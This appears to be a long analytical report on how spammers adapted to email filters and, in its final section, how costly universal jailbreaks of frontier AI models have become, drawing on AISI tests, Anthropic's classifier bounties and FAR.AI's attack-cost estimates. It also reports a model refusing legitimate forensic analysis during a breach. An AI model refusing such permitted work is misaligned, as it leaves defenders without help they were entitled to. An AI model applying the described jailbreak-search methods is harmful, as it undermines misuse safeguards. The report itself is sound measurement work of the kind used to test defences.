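Guerra and colleagues also checked which filter version had the most rules matching each message. Every version except the oldest did best on spam from the year before its release. The January 2007 version was the best match for more than 65% of spam from 2006 but less than 30% of spam from 2007.

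They conclude that spammers dropped their old tactics once a new version of the filter came out. That is plausible, but part of the drop after 2006 may have another cause. The messages came from Guenter's archive. Wang and colleagues report that one of his traps collected a huge number of near-duplicates in 2006 and that he then switched it off, so the make-up of the archive would have changed in 2007 even if spammers had changed nothing. Developers also write rules for the spam they have already seen, so a new version will tend to fit the previous year's spam best, whatever makes spam change.

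Changes in individual techniques are better evidence that spammers reacted to filters. Guerra and colleagues compared how common each sign of spam was before and after SpamAssassin began to check for it. Most became rarer, but some became more common. The table shows some of the largest changes in both directions.

| Sign of spam | Rule added | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
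| Invalid Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Message contains only HTML | 2003 | 28% | 18% |
| Illegal characters in subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer appears to be on a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
| Drug name in sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |

Spammers could easily stop writing subject lines in capitals, so they had no reason to keep a habit that gave them away. Giving up hijacked home computers would have been much harder because they were such a cheap way to send mail. Since matching one rule only adds to a message's spam score, a spammer can keep a useful technique and offset it by avoiding matches with other rules.

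Pu and Webb described both patterns in 2006 and called them extinction and co-existence. In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman later formally defined the patterns and applied the definitions to 169,274 spam messages collected over five years.

### Several generations at once

The newest version of SpamAssassin was the best match for only 60% of the spam from 2010. The 2007 version was the best match for more than 15%, and even older versions were best for the rest. If all spammers had kept up with the filters, the newest version would have been the best match for nearly all the spam. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers were using old software or believed that their old tricks still worked.

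They also sorted the messages into four groups, according to which versions of the filter detected them:

- **Old-fashioned spam (41%).** The oldest version caught 57% of these messages and the newest caught 97%. Many probably mention products like Viagra without any disguise.
- **Spam that the 2007 version learned to catch (36%).** No earlier version caught more than 22%, but the last two caught at least 99%.
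- **Spam that only the 2009 version caught (12%).** The others caught at most a fifth.
- **Spam that no version caught reliably (11%).** The best version caught a third.

The second group became the most common kind of spam around 2004, so it had an advantage over SpamAssassin's content rules for about three years. The third group began to grow in 2007 and had an advantage for about two years. These periods are far longer than the week spammers took to adapt to some of Hotmail's techniques. SpamAssassin released a major version only every year or two, and real users also had blocklists and other protection that the experiment left out.

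Spammers kept sending these kinds of spam after filters learned to detect them. The second group still made up almost half of all spam in 2010, three years after SpamAssassin had learned to catch nearly all of it, and old-fashioned spam made up about a fifth. People may therefore keep using a technique even after a filter learns to catch it.

The developers seem to have written new rules only for kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the total, so a spammer with an unusual technique could do well for years if few others copied it. Removing old rules is also risky. The share of spam that the 2007 version matched best rose again in 2010, and Guerra and colleagues suspect that some spammers had gone back to a trick that the newest version handled less well. They suggest combining old and new filters. Majumdar and Chavan advise continuing to test AI systems against every past attack for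 the same reason.

### How quickly does spam change?

Some evidence suggests that much of spam changes slowly, although *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) notes a common belief that filtering methods become obsolete as fast as people invent them. In 2004, Sullivan ran SpamAssassin's rules on 2,500 spam messages and looked for the main ways the results varied. One pattern that stayed the same over time accounted for 70% of the variation, and one that changed over time accounted for 16%.

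Bhuthegowda (2018), in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, trained a separate filter on each year's mail and tested it on spam from 2000 to 2016. The 2000 filter quickly became less accurate on spam sent after 2001, while the filters from 2005, 2010 and 2015 were accurate on spam from nearly the whole period. These results may not carry over to other mail, because all the legitimate mail came from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Some of the words that counted most towards a message being legitimate were first names such as "Daren", so the filters had partly learned to recognise Enron's mail. There was also much less spam from 2000 to learn from, which may explain the 2000 filter's poor results.

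Tests at the US government-supported Text Retrieval Conference help to reconcile these findings. Researchers ran old and new learning filters on old and new email, and found that the email's age made little difference to how well the filters worked. However, filters trained on the latest spam did much better than those trained on mail even a few weeks old. The likely explanation is that a learning method can stay useful for years, but what it has learned goes out of date within weeks.

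Some of this change is not a response to filters, and filters would have needed retraining even if spammers had never tried to evade them. Fawcett tracked how often certain words appeared in one person's spam during 2002 and found that some came and went with particular products and scams. For example, "Nigeria" and "beneficiary" suddenly became common in the same week, and "Christmas" suddenly became common late in the year. In April 2003, spammers sent a flood of advertisements for playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men, and then mostly stopped.

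### How much email is spam?

The table gives estimates of spam's share of all email sent. This includes the spam that filters block.

| Year | Spam's share of email | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | About 10% | Estimate quoted by Wang and colleagues |
| 2007 | As much as 80% | Published estimate |
| By 2014 | As much as 90% | Estimate quoted by Wang and colleagues |
| 2024 | 47.27% | Kaspersky |
| 2025 | 44.99% | Kaspersky |

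Kaspersky also reported that the share fell throughout 2012 to its lowest level in five years, so the 90% estimate probably describes an earlier peak. In 2025 the share stayed around 43.5% until the last quarter, then reached 52.87% in November.

The early estimates and Kaspersky's figures aren't strictly comparable, and even a careful measurement depends on whose mail is sampled. Kaspersky (2006) said it was analysing 300,000 to 500,000 spam messages a day from trap accounts, samples of email traffic and other sources. Fawcett mentions research collections that ranged from 16.6% to 88.2% spam, and one person whose daily share of spam varied between 32% and 90% within a month.

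Still, the fall since the peak is too large to be explained by sampling alone. A drop in spam's share from 80% to 45% means a drop from four spam messages per legitimate one to about 0.8, a reduction of four-fifths. Part of this may come from growth in legitimate mail, such as receipts and notifications.

### How much spam reaches the inbox?

Far less spam reaches people than these figures suggest. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) repeats a figure of 99.9% for Google's filters, so one spam message in a thousand gets through. If 45% of incoming mail is spam, an inbox behind such a filter would contain about one spam message for every 1,200 legitimate ones. A filter that catches 98% would let through 20 times as much spam, or about one message for every 61 legitimate ones.

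A figure like 99.9% needs caution because it leaves out false positives and depends on what counts as spam. Cormack estimates that people seriously disagree about as many as 3% of messages, which is 30 times the claimed error rate. He adds that filtering is a big business, so vendors' interests may conflict with objective evaluation.

Even a correct average block rate may be a poor measure of how well a filter stops skilled attackers. If most spam is crude and easy to catch, a provider can block 99.9% of all spam and still miss most of the messages from the few people who test their disguises carefully. The average also gives the most weight to whoever sends the most spam.

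Researchers who test spam filters independently rarely have access to a realistic mixture of private mail. Some, including Dalvi and colleagues, used messages from a linguistics mailing list instead. Brunton points out that such messages are unusually easy to distinguish from spam, which makes filters look better than they are.

### Spam written by language models

Language models can reword a message at almost no cost, so one might expect them to make disguise much cheaper. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports a study by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda, which estimated that AI wrote 51% of spam in April 2025. The figure was 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a colleague or supplier. The researchers checked their detection methods on emails sent before ChatGPT's release, almost none of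 which a language model could have written.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) suggests that the better grammar and more formal language of AI-written spam "likely" help it get past filters, and that attackers are testing different wordings to see which work. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, said through Columbia Engineering that AI makes spam harder to detect. But the study analysed malicious emails that Barracuda had detected, so it can't show how many others got past filters, or whether AI wrote a larger share of them.

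*Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) offers a more direct comparison. It tested three filters on known phishing emails (messages that try to trick people into giving up passwords or money), and then on versions that a language model had reworded. The published counts are consistent only if one swaps the columns for true positives and true negatives. With that correction, each filter received 600 phishing emails, and the table shows how many it missed.

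| Filter | Original emails | Reworded | Reworded after the model saw examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 (1.8%) | 41 (6.8%) | 117 (19.5%) |
| Proofpoint | 8 (1.3%) | 46 (7.7%) | 95 (15.8%) |
| SpamAssassin | 24 (4.0%) | 55 (9.2%) | 135 (22.5%) |

Rewording made Gmail's filter miss up to ten times as many messages, although it still caught four-fifths of the reworded ones. The original emails came from a public collection, so the filters' developers may well have seen them, and rewording by a person might have had a similar effect. The test conditions also seem to have differed from normal use. Gmail's filter flagged 27 of 600 legitimate messages, or 4.5%, which would be intolerable in a real inbox. Nobody retrained the filters on the reworded messages, so the result describes the period just after spammers change their wording.

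Teesside University describes a test with a much worse result, in which Gmail let through 86% of 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4 and Outlook let through 96%, while Yahoo blocked 90%. The providers' results differ so much that they probably depend on more than the writing. The test also didn't include similar emails written by people, so it can't show whether AI made the difference.

Defenders can use language models too. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested two, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, as filters on emails that included AI-written variants of real ones. Both were good at detecting phishing without special training, but struggled to distinguish ordinary spam from legitimate mail, where the boundary is partly a matter of taste. In *SoK* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues reviewed 56 papers on the use of language models to write phishing messages and concluded that developers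 need to test defences against many models and many ways of using them.

There is stronger evidence that AI makes phishing more persuasive. In an experiment with 7,700 participants, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found that emails personalized with information from the web got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. Generic emails did equally well whether a person or a language model wrote them, so the gain came from the personal details, which AI can now add at very little cost.

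This matters for filters because it raises the value of each message that gets through. In the earlier example of a stricter threshold, delivery was worth 5 to the spammer, and a threshold of −4.5 was enough to deter them. If delivery were worth three times as much, the threshold would have to be −19.5, and the filter would block almost all legitimate mail.

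## Which predictions did the history of spam bear out?

In every filtering game, the spammer's choices depend on how much a delivered message earns and how much it costs to disguise and send. Between 2008 and 2012, researchers estimated some of these amounts for real spammers, so we can check whether the games describe the spam business accurately.

### How many messages make one sale?

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how many people try to buy from spam without sending any of their own. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers that take orders from its operators). The researchers ran eight of the computers that relayed orders to Storm's spam senders, and changed the links in the messages passing through them. Anyone who clicked a changed link reached the researchers' harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. The copy showed an error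 at the checkout, so the study counted attempted purchases.

| Stage | Total over 26 days | Number per sale |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | 12.4 million |
| Emails that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million | 3 million |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 376 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 1 |

The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88. The researchers' relays handled about 1.5% of Storm's activity, so the whole botnet's pharmacy sales were probably around $7,000 a day. A widely quoted claim at the time was "millions and millions of dollars every day".

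With so few purchases, the true average for a campaign of this size could plausibly be from 19 to 40. Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their rates to other spam.

### When does sending more make up for a better filter?

Storm's pharmacy spam earned about $7.90 per million emails. Pharmacies typically paid spammers 40–50% of each sale, so a spammer's share was at most about $4 per million.

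Suppose a better filter halves the number of messages that reach people. The spammer now needs to send 24.8 million messages per sale instead of 12.4 million, and earns $2 per million instead of $4. Sending twice as many messages restores the spammer's revenue, but it restores the profit only if sending is free. If a million messages originally earned R and cost *c* to send, the spammer has to send (R − *c*)/(R/2 − *c*) times as many messages to make the same total profit.

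| Cost of sending a million | Profit per million before | Profit per million after | Messages needed for the same total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4 | $2 | 2 times as many |
| $0.50 | $3.50 | $1.50 | 2.3 times as many |
| $1 | $3 | $1 | 3 times as many |
| $1.50 | $2.50 | $0.50 | 5 times as many |
| $2 | $2 | $0 | No number is enough |

A better filter can lead to more spam if sending costs less than half of what the messages used to earn, or end it if sending costs more.

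Spammers who hired a botnet paid a little under $80 per million messages, about 20 times what the pharmacy campaign could afford. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators ran the campaign themselves, and that their main expense was roughly the pay of two or three good programmers. That expense hardly depends on the number of messages, so Storm was probably near the top of the table, where doubling the volume makes up for the filter. This helps explain how spam's share of email could grow while filters improved.

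Sending more emails has limits, however. The campaign sent 347.6 million emails to 213.8 million different addresses, so many people received more than one, and each extra copy presumably produces fewer sales than the first.

### Who pays for spam?

Spammers earn very little compared with the harm they do. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. Spam therefore costs other people about $100 for every dollar it brings in, and more if we include costs outside the United States.

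Spam is far from a zero-sum game, since taking a dollar from spammers can be worth much more than a dollar to everyone else. That is a good reason to look for places where spammers' income is easy to cut. Some of the zero-sum results still hold, because Roussillon and Loiseau's proof allows the defender's loss to be a fixed multiple of the attacker's gain.

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for weak points in the spam business in *Click Trajectories*. From August to October 2010, they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam, visited the sites and worked out who was behind them. Most spammers worked on commission for affiliate programmes, which ran the online shops and shipped the goods. The researchers then placed more than 100 orders and identified the bank that received the money for 76 of them. These payments went to only 13 banks, three of which served the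 programmes behind more than 95% of the goods advertised in spam.

| What the business needs | Largest suppliers | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Web domains | One registrar had almost 40% | Under $1 each, within minutes |
| Web hosting | One company had just over 10% | From about $30 a month, on demand |
| Card payments | Three banks had over 95% | Setup fees and days or weeks of delay |

The last column matters more than the middle one, because a spammer can replace even a registrar with 40% of the domains almost immediately. Levchenko and colleagues therefore proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the few banks that served spammers. They expected this to damage the whole business but had no data to test it at the time.

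Most of the game models were published after the behaviour they describe had begun, so matching it was an easier test than predicting it would have been. Spammers were already disguising words in 2003, a year before Dalvi and colleagues published their game. A model can still correctly explain earlier behaviour, but its developers may have chosen its assumptions to fit that behaviour.

### Filters that ignore adaptation get worse

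This prediction has the most support. Spammers got past some of Hotmail's new techniques within a week, and learning filters did noticeably worse when their training mail was a few weeks old.

Spam changes partly because spammers adapt to filters and partly because the products and scams it promotes come and go. Many tactics became rarer after SpamAssassin added rules against them, but this is weaker evidence of adaptation than it seems. Developers write rules against tactics that are common at the time, and a tactic at its peak will tend to become rarer whatever the filter does. Hotmail's experience is stronger evidence, because the filtering techniques had worked on years of stored mail and failed only after spammers could react to them.

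The games overestimate how much filters decline. Dalvi and colleagues' ordinary filter could miss all the spam because every simulated spammer knew the filter and responded perfectly. Real spammers were much less consistent, and some were still sending old-fashioned spam in 2010. An outdated filter can therefore remain quite good against people who don't study it, even though it is nearly useless against those who do.

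### Disguise costs the spammer responses

In the games, a disguised message is worth less to the spammer. Kantarcioglu and colleagues attribute this to lower response rates, which sounds plausible, since a garbled advertisement should sell less. There is little direct evidence for this. Kanich and colleagues measured responses but didn't compare disguised messages with plain ones.

In one of Kantarcioglu and colleagues' simulations, an undisguised spam message earned 0.19 on average, where 1 is the profit from a message that always gets through. Disguises that didn't reduce the profit raised this average to 0.50. When each unit of change reduced the profit by 0.2, the best disguise found raised the average only to 0.20, so disguise was hardly worth the trouble. Real spammers disguised their messages constantly, which suggests that they usually lost few responses by doing so, if the model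 is roughly right.

The Storm botnet's software filled in spam templates automatically, so every message was different and nobody had to garble the sales pitch. Language models have made rewording even easier, apparently without making generic phishing emails less persuasive.

Image spam is an exception that supports the prediction. It stayed uncommon in Guenter's archive, perhaps because email services hid the pictures.

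The larger costs were mostly fixed costs, which the games leave out. According to Kanich and colleagues, blocklists led spammers to build large botnets, and content filters led them to write software that varied each message. An operator who sends billions of messages barely notices these costs, but they can keep a small spammer out of the business. Filters may therefore have reduced the number of spammers more than the amount of spam. This fits Kanich and colleagues' suggestion that only organisations with a complete team could run such campaigns profitably.

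### Features that are costly to fake take over

Kantarcioglu and colleagues predict that a filter should come to rely on features that spammers can't easily change. As evidence, they cite 2005, when spam's share of email fell after providers began checking senders' internet addresses and blocking port 25, the channel through which a hijacked home computer would send mail directly. The fall came before the model, so this is an explanation after the fact. The fall probably didn't last, since one estimate for 2007 puts spam at as much as 80% of email.

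Blocking port 25 worked on the computers it covered, but there were plenty of others to infect. Each computer newly infected by Storm tested whether it could reach a mail server through that port, and if it couldn't, it took no part in sending spam.

The price of getting around sender checks also fell. Blocklists made clean internet addresses valuable, which gave criminals a reason to supply them in bulk. Levchenko and colleagues give prices of about $200 per thousand hijacked computers in Western countries and $5–10 per thousand in Asia. But in the games, the penalty for faking a feature is fixed.

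Defenders can push the price of fake accounts up again. Google (2015) reports that it studied how criminals registered accounts in bulk and made fake Google accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market. The effect on a spammer depends on what share of their costs goes to accounts. If that share is a tenth, total costs rise by only 3–4%.

Sender checks became a central part of spam filtering, as the model predicts, but another advantage may explain much of their success. A server can use them to refuse a message before reading it, which saves computing, so providers would have wanted them even if they were no harder to evade than content filters. At one British internet provider in late 2008, sender checks and other simple tests stopped between 32% and 56% of spam before it reached the content filter. The content filter still had to deal with the rest, so the features that were harder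 to evade supplemented the easier ones without replacing them.

The limit on spam complaints that Google and Yahoo introduced in 2024 is better evidence, and it is hard for spammers to get around. The models appeared years before this rule, although providers had long been moving in that direction.

### Tactics cycle or mix

When no fixed pair of strategies is stable, the games predict that both sides will keep switching or choose at random. Spammers did use many tactics at once, which looks like a mixed strategy. But at a mixed equilibrium, all the tactics in use must be equally profitable, or spammers would drop the worse ones.

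Guerra and colleagues' results allow a rough check. The newest version of SpamAssassin missed 3% of old-fashioned spam and at least two-thirds of the hardest kind. For both kinds to earn the same per message sent, an old-fashioned message that got through would have to earn about 22 times as much as a well-disguised one. Lower production costs for old-fashioned spam can't offset much of this gap, because varying messages cost the Storm botnet so little.

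A more likely explanation is that spammers faced many different filters. Kanich and colleagues had the Storm botnet send its pharmacy spam to test accounts as well, and counted how many messages reached the inbox.

| Filter | Messages in the inbox per million sent |
|---|---|
| Hotmail | 0 |
| Yahoo | 17 |
| Gmail | 68 |
| A Barracuda filter at a university department | 1,310 |

Across the campaign, every million messages led to about 30 visits to the pharmacy. That is more than the number per million that reached Yahoo inboxes, even though hardly anyone who sees spam clicks on it. Most visitors must have used email services with weaker filters, or looked in their spam folders. A tactic that no longer works against the best filters can stay profitable for years if enough people have worse ones. The variety of tactics therefore probably reflects the variety of filters and spammers, and is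 little evidence of whether anyone was playing a mixed strategy.

An old trick apparently returned in 2010, which is some evidence of cycling. More often, spammers moved on to something new, such as pictures or notifications from other companies' websites. A game with a fixed list of disguises can't produce new ones, so this pattern looks more like Majumdar and Chavan's model in which new weaknesses keep appearing.

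Dritsoula and colleagues advise choosing among filters at random. No large provider is clearly on record as having done this, so the history of spam doesn't show whether the advice is good.

### Spam continues until it stops paying

If spam is profitable, removing some of the spammers' equipment should reduce spam only until they replace the equipment. An event in 2008 came close to an experimental test of this prediction.

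McColo, a Californian company, hosted the control servers of six major botnets. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists, says that it and others had warned about McColo for several years. On 11 November 2008, after a *Washington Post* investigation, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off. The botnets' hijacked computers around the world stopped receiving commands. Spam fell by 50–75%, according to *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well* (Hines, 2009).

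On 7 February 2009, less than three months after the McColo shutdown, Hines was already describing its effect as short-lived. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that spam had fallen in 87% of the regions that sent it, but that the total volume had returned to its earlier level.

The likely reason is that a botnet was cheap to rebuild. At $200 per thousand, 100,000 hijacked Western computers would cost $20,000. If Storm's operators kept half of their $7,000 in daily pharmacy sales, they could earn that in about six days. This estimate is rough because the prices and sales figures come from different years, but it suggests that takedowns alone would have to come about once a week to make such a business unprofitable.

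The fall in volume also overstates how much users gained. In *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Clayton (2009) examined the mail of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the shutdown, the provider rejected up to 900,000 messages a day because they were addressed to people who didn't exist, and afterwards it rejected about 50,000. The spam that blocklists caught also fell by more than spam as a whole. Much of the spam that disappeared was therefore the easiest kind to block.

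A different weakness of shutting down the advertised websites is that it can come too late. Most of the people who visited Kanich and colleagues' pharmacy did so within a day of Storm sending the email, so a spammer whose site survives for a day has already had most of its visitors. This resembles the case in which an attacker gets most of the benefit at once, before any repair.

Pressure on payments was more effective because it reduced what each sale was worth. In June 2011, Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeit goods and increased the fines for banks that served them. Companies whose products were copied made test purchases and reported the sellers' accounts. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed the banking arrangements of 40 affiliate programmes over two years.

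Losing an account was expensive. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and the merchant could lose all the money held back. A shop with sales of $1 million a month could lose up to $600,000 and then go weeks without a replacement account. Online sales of counterfeit software by credit card collapsed. Pharmacies suffered less, which McCoy and colleagues attribute to less careful targeting, but some programmes closed and others lost orders or turned to riskier ways of taking payments.

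This is the best example of a prediction made before the evidence. Levchenko and colleagues had explained why payments were the weak point, although some companies and officials had independently reached the same conclusion and were negotiating with the card networks in 2010. Several researchers worked on both studies, so a test by another group would have been more convincing.

The prediction came from tracing the spam business's costs rather than from a game-theoretic model of filtering, but it follows the same logic as Majumdar and Chavan's condition for deterrence. In their example with discovery and repair rates of 1, cutting the attacker's monthly gain from 4 to 1 would be just enough to deter the attacker, with no change to the developer's work.

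However, McCoy and colleagues' main results concern sales and bank accounts, and spam as a whole continued. A fraudster who steals passwords doesn't need an account that accepts credit cards, so pressure on payments couldn't stop that kind of spam and may have made it relatively more attractive.

Law enforcement had a smaller direct effect on these businesses. Authorities shut down some affiliate programmes, but only where they had jurisdiction, and selling the goods may not have been illegal in the countries where the banks were. But Visa could fine a member bank in any country or expel it from the network. The White House helped card companies and brand owners agree on how to handle complaints, so governments contributed partly by getting private companies to act.

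### What if a few companies run most email?

The filtering games usually have one filter, but real spammers choose among millions of mailboxes behind different filters. In 2008, Hotmail, Yahoo and Gmail together accounted for only about a sixth of the addresses on the Storm botnet's lists. Large providers have since become much more important, which changes the contest even if no filter improves.

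In Kanich and colleagues' test, someone who moved from the Barracuda filter to Gmail would have received about 95% less of Storm's pharmacy spam. The exact number means little, because the test covered one campaign and the department had made its Barracuda filter slightly more permissive than the default. But some of the improvement people noticed over the years may have come from changing providers, and anyone using a model of a single filter would wrongly attribute that part to the filter getting better.

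A large provider also sees more copies of each spam campaign, so it can recognise a new one sooner, and it can impose rules on senders because they need to reach its users. But a weakness in its filter lets spammers reach far more people. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, if ten times as many users make a weakness worth ten times as much to an attacker, the provider has to find weaknesses ten times as fast to deter the same attacker, or both find and repair them about three times as fast.

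## Are jailbreaks becoming harder to find, as spam became harder to deliver?

Researchers who study spam can count the messages that reach an inbox. Successful jailbreaks are harder to count, because often only the attacker knows about them. Testers therefore measure how much time or money it takes to find one. By that measure, the best-defended models have become much harder to jailbreak since 2024, at least on the subjects that worry their developers most. Experts can still jailbreak them, and many of the criminals whose records have come to light succeeded with little effort.

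### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. Its staff pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. When AISI reports how long these took to find, it counts attacks that work across a range of malicious requests and get answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

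AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to get past the second's. AISI has still found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

Another 40-fold rise in the next six months would be surprising. The expert used a public attack on the first model but had to invent one for the second, and a developer can get the large gain from blocking public attacks only once.

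Even a single rise of this size matters in Majumdar and Chavan's game. If the same effort finds weaknesses at one-fortieth the rate, θ, the attractiveness of the attack, also falls to one-fortieth. In the example with θ = 4, the discovery rate times the repair rate would then need to be only 0.1 to deter the attacker. But θ also includes the attacker's reward, which rises as models become more capable, and a 40-fold rise in that reward would cancel the improvement.

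Progress has also been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about AISI's tests, describes one model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

More capable models aren't automatically harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. Davies attributes most of the improvement in resistance to companies' investment in filters and training. AISI's attacks have also improved each time defenders made progress, so its experts could probably break 2025's models faster today than they did then.

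AISI's newer results are mostly about cybersecurity. In spring 2026, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, fared no better before its launch. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's own safety report, says that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing and developed some of them in only hours. OpenAI reproduced these attacks and took measures against them. If it did so between rounds, the pattern resembles the case where a developer keeps fixing weaknesses and new ones keep turning up.

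The 2026 figure of six hours is for cybersecurity, and the 2025 figure of seven hours is for biology. Cybersecurity is harder to filter, so the difference does not show a decline.

### Thousands of hours against one set of filters

Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2025, on a much larger scale. The table covers the prototype, the improved version and the 2026 successor by Cunningham and colleagues.

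| Version | Testing time | Universal jailbreaks | Harmless requests blocked | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Over 3,000 hours | None | Too many for a real product | Too much for a real product |
| Improved version, 2025 | About 3,700 hours | One | About 0.38% | 23.7% |
| Successor, 2026 | About 1,700 hours | None | At most 0.05% | About 1% |

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of the prototype, and 183 people tried for two months. None got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions.

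The improved version blocked far fewer harmless requests. In an automated test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then put it online for a week in February 2025 and invited the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants, four got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

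Against the successor, testers made about 198,000 attempts and found one "high-risk vulnerability", which fell short of a universal jailbreak.

These results don't show that the successor is harder to break. If it were exactly as hard to break as the improved version, with one universal jailbreak found per 3,700 hours on average, there would still be a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. Anthropic did clearly achieve similar protection while blocking at least 87% fewer harmless requests and using a small fraction of the computing power. Moving a filter's threshold can't achieve this, because it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

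The hours in the table also can't be compared with AISI's. Members of the public spent an average of 11 hours each on the 2025 version, and almost all of them failed, whereas AISI's staff look for jailbreaks professionally. The rate at which effort leads to discoveries (*r* in Majumdar and Chavan's model) probably differs between attackers by a factor of hundreds, so a defence that stops nearly everyone may delay a specialist by only a day.

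OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, show how a developer can use inside information to find weaknesses before outsiders do. In its safety report, OpenAI (2026) says that four private firms found no jailbreak that met its criteria for both reach and usefulness, even though it told them which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, which it then took measures against. One part of this work used about 200,000 hours of AI chip time. OpenAI's automated attackers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which outsiders can't see.

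Astra also refuses far more of the jailbreaks in OpenAI's standard set. On cybersecurity requests, it resisted 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6. On high-risk biology requests, it resisted 97.3%, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores seem to reflect mainly the models' own training, because GPT-5.6 Sol did very well in other tests that included the filters around it.

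This improvement came with more false positives. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests blocked also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns users that the safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including cyber defence. Such delays can cause harm. When attackers broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data, which delayed the response, according to Cisco Talos.

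### What does a jailbreak cost?

Time is hard to compare across testers, so FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tried to put a price on jailbreaks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, ran the same attacks against four leading models in July 2026. They started with 67 known techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester put together.

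The full test had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and only if it again worked on half did they run all 72. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

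| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost per universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000 |

FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on the random attacks and found 63 universal jailbreaks, an average cost of $58 per jailbreak.

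An attacker usually needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. The researchers therefore also estimated what that would cost. Their imaginary attacker tries random combinations on eight requests each, runs a longer test of about 100 requests on the promising ones, and stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is roughly

price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried before one works.

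An attacker needs about 16 tries on average to find a working combination if 63 in 1,000 work, and about 56 if 18 in 1,000 work. The researchers raise the estimate if many of the working combinations are near-duplicates, because 63 versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than 63 different ideas. The resulting estimates are $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the area, and $307 to $581 for Gemini. They exclude biology, where the random search found no working combinations on any model.

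Both measures rank the same model as weaker, but they agree on little else. Cyber was the cheapest of the four areas in which to jailbreak Grok by average cost, at $24, but the most expensive by expected cost, at $206. It is safer to read these figures as "a few hundred dollars at most" than as prices. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that they measure difficulty and that nobody would pay them on a market. They also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

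Skill matters more than money. Of the expert's combinations, 77% were universal on Grok and 46% on Gemini, so an equally skilled attacker would need only one or two tries.

The $14,000 figure for the other two models is a lower bound. When a search finds nothing, a small share of attacks may still work. If 3 in every 1,000 random combinations worked, the chance of finding none in 1,000 tries would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 work, in which case a random search would need more than 330 combinations on average. The bound is the estimated cost of trying that many.

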